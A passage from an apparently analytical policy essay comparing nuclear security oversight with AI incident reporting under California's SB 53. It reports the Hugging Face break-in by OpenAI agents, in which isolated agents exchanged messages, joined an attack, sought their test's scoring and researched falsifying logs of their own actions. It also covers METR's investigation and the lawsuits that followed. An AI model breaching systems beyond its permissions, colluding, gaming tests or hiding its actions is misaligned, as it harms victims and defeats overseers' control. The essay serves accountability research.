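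The public part of the 2012 package reveals slightly more than the NRC probably intended. The NRC put the results for two nuclear fuel facilities in the protected attachment, but the total in the letter is 155 findings at all sites, 12 of them above very low significance, while the public tables for power plants add up to 151 and 11. The fuel facilities must therefore have had four findings, one of them above very low significance. This probably helps no attacker, but a regulator that publishes totals should check what readers can work out by subtraction. An outsider can check that the numbers add up, but not that the inspectors rated the findings correctly.

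### Courts, hearings and state officials

Someone who thinks the NRC has misapplied section 147 can go to court under the procedure for refused freedom-of-information requests. The agency has to justify its decision, and the judge considers the question afresh. The judge can read the document in private, but the person suing has to argue without having seen it.

Parties to a licensing hearing can sometimes see the document itself. A neighbour who opposes a licence change can ask for SGI if she passes the background checks, needs the information to argue a specific objection, and has the expertise to use it. If she disputes a refusal, the hearing's presiding officer decides. This is a valuable check because it lets an opponent of the company see protected details. But she may struggle to frame a specific objection before seeing the evidence, and she has to know there is something to object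 to. The residents of Erwin didn't know, because the NRC had withheld the notice of their right to a hearing.

Macfarlane's letter also offered inspection reports to the state liaison officers whom governors appoint to deal with the NRC. Local police usually attend the planning for mock attacks and watch them take place. State officials, congressional representatives and the Government Accountability Office have also observed some of these exercises. Observers can notice things that a report leaves out, such as guards who seem to know when the attack is coming.

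### Watchdogs and inspectors

The NRC's Inspector General investigates the agency itself. The office can read protected files, and it reports to Congress as well as to the commissioners. In December 2002 it published a report on Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the corroded reactor lid. The report found that NRC staff had let the plant run past the end of 2001 without the inspections they had wanted, in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this, but the public could read both sides. The office doesn't appear to have published any comparable finding on the secrecy at Oconee. It can only recommend changes.

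Inspectors impose the quickest consequences. If mock attackers "destroy" a complete set of vital equipment and the defence plan proves inadequate, the plant must normally add temporary protection before the inspection team leaves the area. The NRC sometimes allows a day or two more. The team or an inspector based at the plant then checks that the protection works. The NRC doesn't need publicity to enforce this because it can order a plant to make repairs or shut down. An AI regulator without such powers would depend much more on public pressure.

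### What AI oversight has instead

AI oversight has only partial equivalents of these checks:

| Nuclear check | Closest equivalent for AI in the United States |
|---|---|
| **Committees of Congress can read protected details** | California officials may pass incident reports to the state Legislature, but don't have to |
| **Courts can review a decision to withhold** | In California, the records exemption covers every critical safety incident report |
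| **Opponents in licensing hearings can apply for access** | None, because the country doesn't license AI developers |
| **State officials can read inspection reports** | State attorneys general can demand documents |
| **The Inspector General investigates the regulator** | General auditors, such as the California State Auditor |
| **Inspectors visit the plants** | Outside evaluators whom a company invites |

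Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets a judge ask whether disclosure would make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from disclosure whether or not releasing them would help an attacker, so a judge would have no reason to consider that question.

SB 53 also lacks a routine way to check what companies report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support this argument.

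### Employees who report problems

SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers from retaliation when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers reports of a violation of the law or of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

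The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. In the earlier example, the engineer who manages storage is the person most likely to notice the three-week gap in weight security, but she might not qualify, and a contractor doing the same job wouldn't. US nuclear law also protects people who work for a plant's contractors.

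California's general whistleblower law protects more employees than SB 53 does, but mainly when they report a violation of the law, and an unfixed jailbreak may not violate any law. SB 53 protects qualifying employees who report to officials or colleagues, but not those who go to a newspaper, so their reports may end up in the same confidential files as the company's own.

### Six days at OpenAI

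After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

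Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. They had also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Without the investigation, the public would probably not have had an independent account of this.

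For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of individual agents' work, all selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra records, but the episode also shows how much a first version can miss when the company selects the evidence.

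But the investigation covered only part of what accountability requires. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intruders had got, whether similar incidents formed a pattern, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators' report helps readers understand what failed but hardly helps them judge OpenAI's response. They have OpenAI's own report for that, which METR didn't see before publication and didn't try to confirm.

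OpenAI also set the terms. It could redact any non-public information, although the investigators could describe the scope and state whether important redactions remained. They reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. They couldn't run the unreleased model that was responsible for most of the attack. Because there was far too much material to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

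The investigators acknowledge in a footnote to the report that they knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right to enter wouldn't have had to consider whether the company would invite her back.

METR wants more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, researchers conducting a thorough investigation would be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter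 wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if necessary.

### Demands for documents

Government lawyers can seek information from a company without waiting for it to volunteer any. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, state attorneys general asked OpenAI for everything it had on any earlier case in which its models had broken into a computer system. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

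The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent similar demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Each ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials will let the agency compare what a company advertised with what its engineers knew. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too.

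These powers are strong, but officials choose when to use them and against which companies. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is pursuing the worst offender or a company that has annoyed the administration. If every developer had to publish the same basic facts about its failures, outsiders could check the agency's choice more easily.

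### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

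Bonta is using one law against unfair business practices and another against public nuisances. He argues in part that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. These published promises gave the state something to enforce, but other companies may respond by promising less.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under investigation by OpenAI. But someone who had read all of OpenAI's public disclosures would have learned of at most about a third of the incidents, and could not have known that the rest existed.

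OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

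The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation it proves. It would have to prove at least 200 violations against both to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits from the alleged violations, would matter much more, but either order could take years.

Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, well after Hugging Face and OpenAI had told the public about the break-in, and served its subpoena on the 30th. A court filing then revealed the figure of more than 80 incidents without describing how to repeat an attack. Secret evidence can produce public accountability, but in this case an official first had to know there was something to investigate.

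### Independent investigations and safe harbours

A September paper from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from victims, independent researchers, AI companies and government evaluators. It recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Under such a requirement, the three findings in the example could become reportable, depending on how the law defined a near miss.

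Other recommendations would help outsiders judge the response to an incident. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation, and developers would have to preserve specified data for investigators. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would follow up to make sure they carried them out. METR's investigation did not include this follow-up. In Congress, six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on independent evaluation and reporting, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

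GovAI also recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which would give companies some legal protection in return for candid, early reports. This partly conflicts with the third ability, because a company that gains protection by reporting its own failures may escape a consequence it deserves. In the California case, however, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and the number appeared in a lawsuit against it. Other companies might therefore want legal protection before making similar disclosures.

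A narrow safe harbour could reduce the conflict. US aviation has used one for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the authorities can still find that the pilot broke the rule. An AI version could waive fines for a failure that the developer reported promptly and fully, but not for hiding the failure, lying about it or failing to fix it. Victims should remain free to sue, and the developer's name should still become public so that customers and investors can put pressure on the company even when the fine is waived.

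### Why outsiders may not trust insiders

Even if all these channels worked, the public would mostly be relying on insiders to check other insiders. The people qualified to judge a plant's defences or a model's filters tend to come from the same industry, and those who see the secret evidence can't publicly explain their conclusions. When a senator makes a reassuring statement, the public can't tell from it whether the senator has read the protected attachment.

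The mock attackers who tested the power plants had backgrounds in nuclear security. In its 2012 report, the NRC acknowledged that this could create conflicts of interest, and said it had watched for them and hadn't detected any. That may be true, but readers have only the NRC's word for it. The report also shows that every company's result was Green on a performance measure for alarm and detection equipment, based on data the companies supplied voluntarily.

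Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders have no way to check them. If a regulator announces eleven filter outages in a quarter, a customer who remembers one can't tell whether it was counted. The total would look just as plausible if the regulator had missed half the outages or a company had left some out.

This objection is right about totals and trust. It is a weaker argument for publishing techniques, because publishing them would let outsiders test a repair but wouldn't reveal what a company had left out.

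### What a named entry would add

A regulator can restore much of the accountability lost to secrecy by publishing the company's name, the severity of each weakness, and how long the company took to fix it. As with light redaction, publishing these facts carries little risk when the weakness is a jailbreak. The regulator can delay publishing them for a gap in the security of model weights until the company has fixed it.

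Particular people can contradict a named entry in a way they cannot contradict a total. A researcher who reported a jailbreak in January will notice if the entry gives March as the date of discovery. A former employee may know that the repair failed. The company has to consider that these people might speak up, even if they never do, and a false entry can become evidence in court. Outsiders can also compare an entry with what the company promised. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 with a model called GPT-5.3 Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. The group could hardly have made that accusation about an unnamed company.

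The entries could mislead in other ways. A company that searches hard for weaknesses will have more to list, so a bad record may partly reflect good monitoring. Publishing how much testing each company does would help readers allow for this. Severity ratings also depend on judgement, so someone other than the company should assign them.

Named entries would also make the regulator easier to judge if each one included the dates on which the regulator received the report and tested the repair. The 2012 report offers a modest precedent. It lists the titles of nine confidential security advisories that the NRC sent to companies in 2011, including one about recently identified equipment problems. The list shows that the agency warned the industry but does not reveal which equipment was faulty.

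### The three findings as totals and as named entries

Suppose the regulator publishes something about the example on 31 March, when the jailbreak is still open:

| | Entry in a total | Named entry | Who could contradict a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | One weakness still open | Developer A, high severity, open for 30 days | Whoever first reported it; an evaluator who has the technique |
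| **Weights gap** | One weakness fixed | Developer A, high severity, fixed a day after discovery | An employee or inspector who can read the access records |
| **Filter outage** | One weakness fixed | Developer A, low severity, lasted three hours | Customers who kept records of the model's answers |

The named entry works best for the jailbreak. Without seeing the inputs, customers can ask why the repair is taking so long, and legislators can ask the regulator whether it has tested anything. If the developer falsely announced a repair, an evaluator could run variations of the technique and publish the result.

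The outage probably should have no consequences. But if Developer A has five such entries in a year and its rivals have one each, a hospital choosing a model has a reason to prefer a rival's. Totals across developers would hide that difference. If the outage had really lasted three days, some customers might find answers in their own records that a working filter would have blocked.

The weights gap is the hardest case for the reply. "Fixed a day after discovery" leaves out the three weeks in which the developer didn't notice the gap, so the entry should also include how long the weakness existed. More importantly, almost nobody outside the company can check the entry. Customers wouldn't notice an access control with the wrong settings, and a thief would have no reason to reveal the theft. If the developer claimed that nobody got in, the public would have to trust the people who had read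 the access records. The regulator therefore needs its own inspector to read those records, a law that protects the storage engineer if she disagrees, and a line in the public entry stating whether anyone outside the company has checked.
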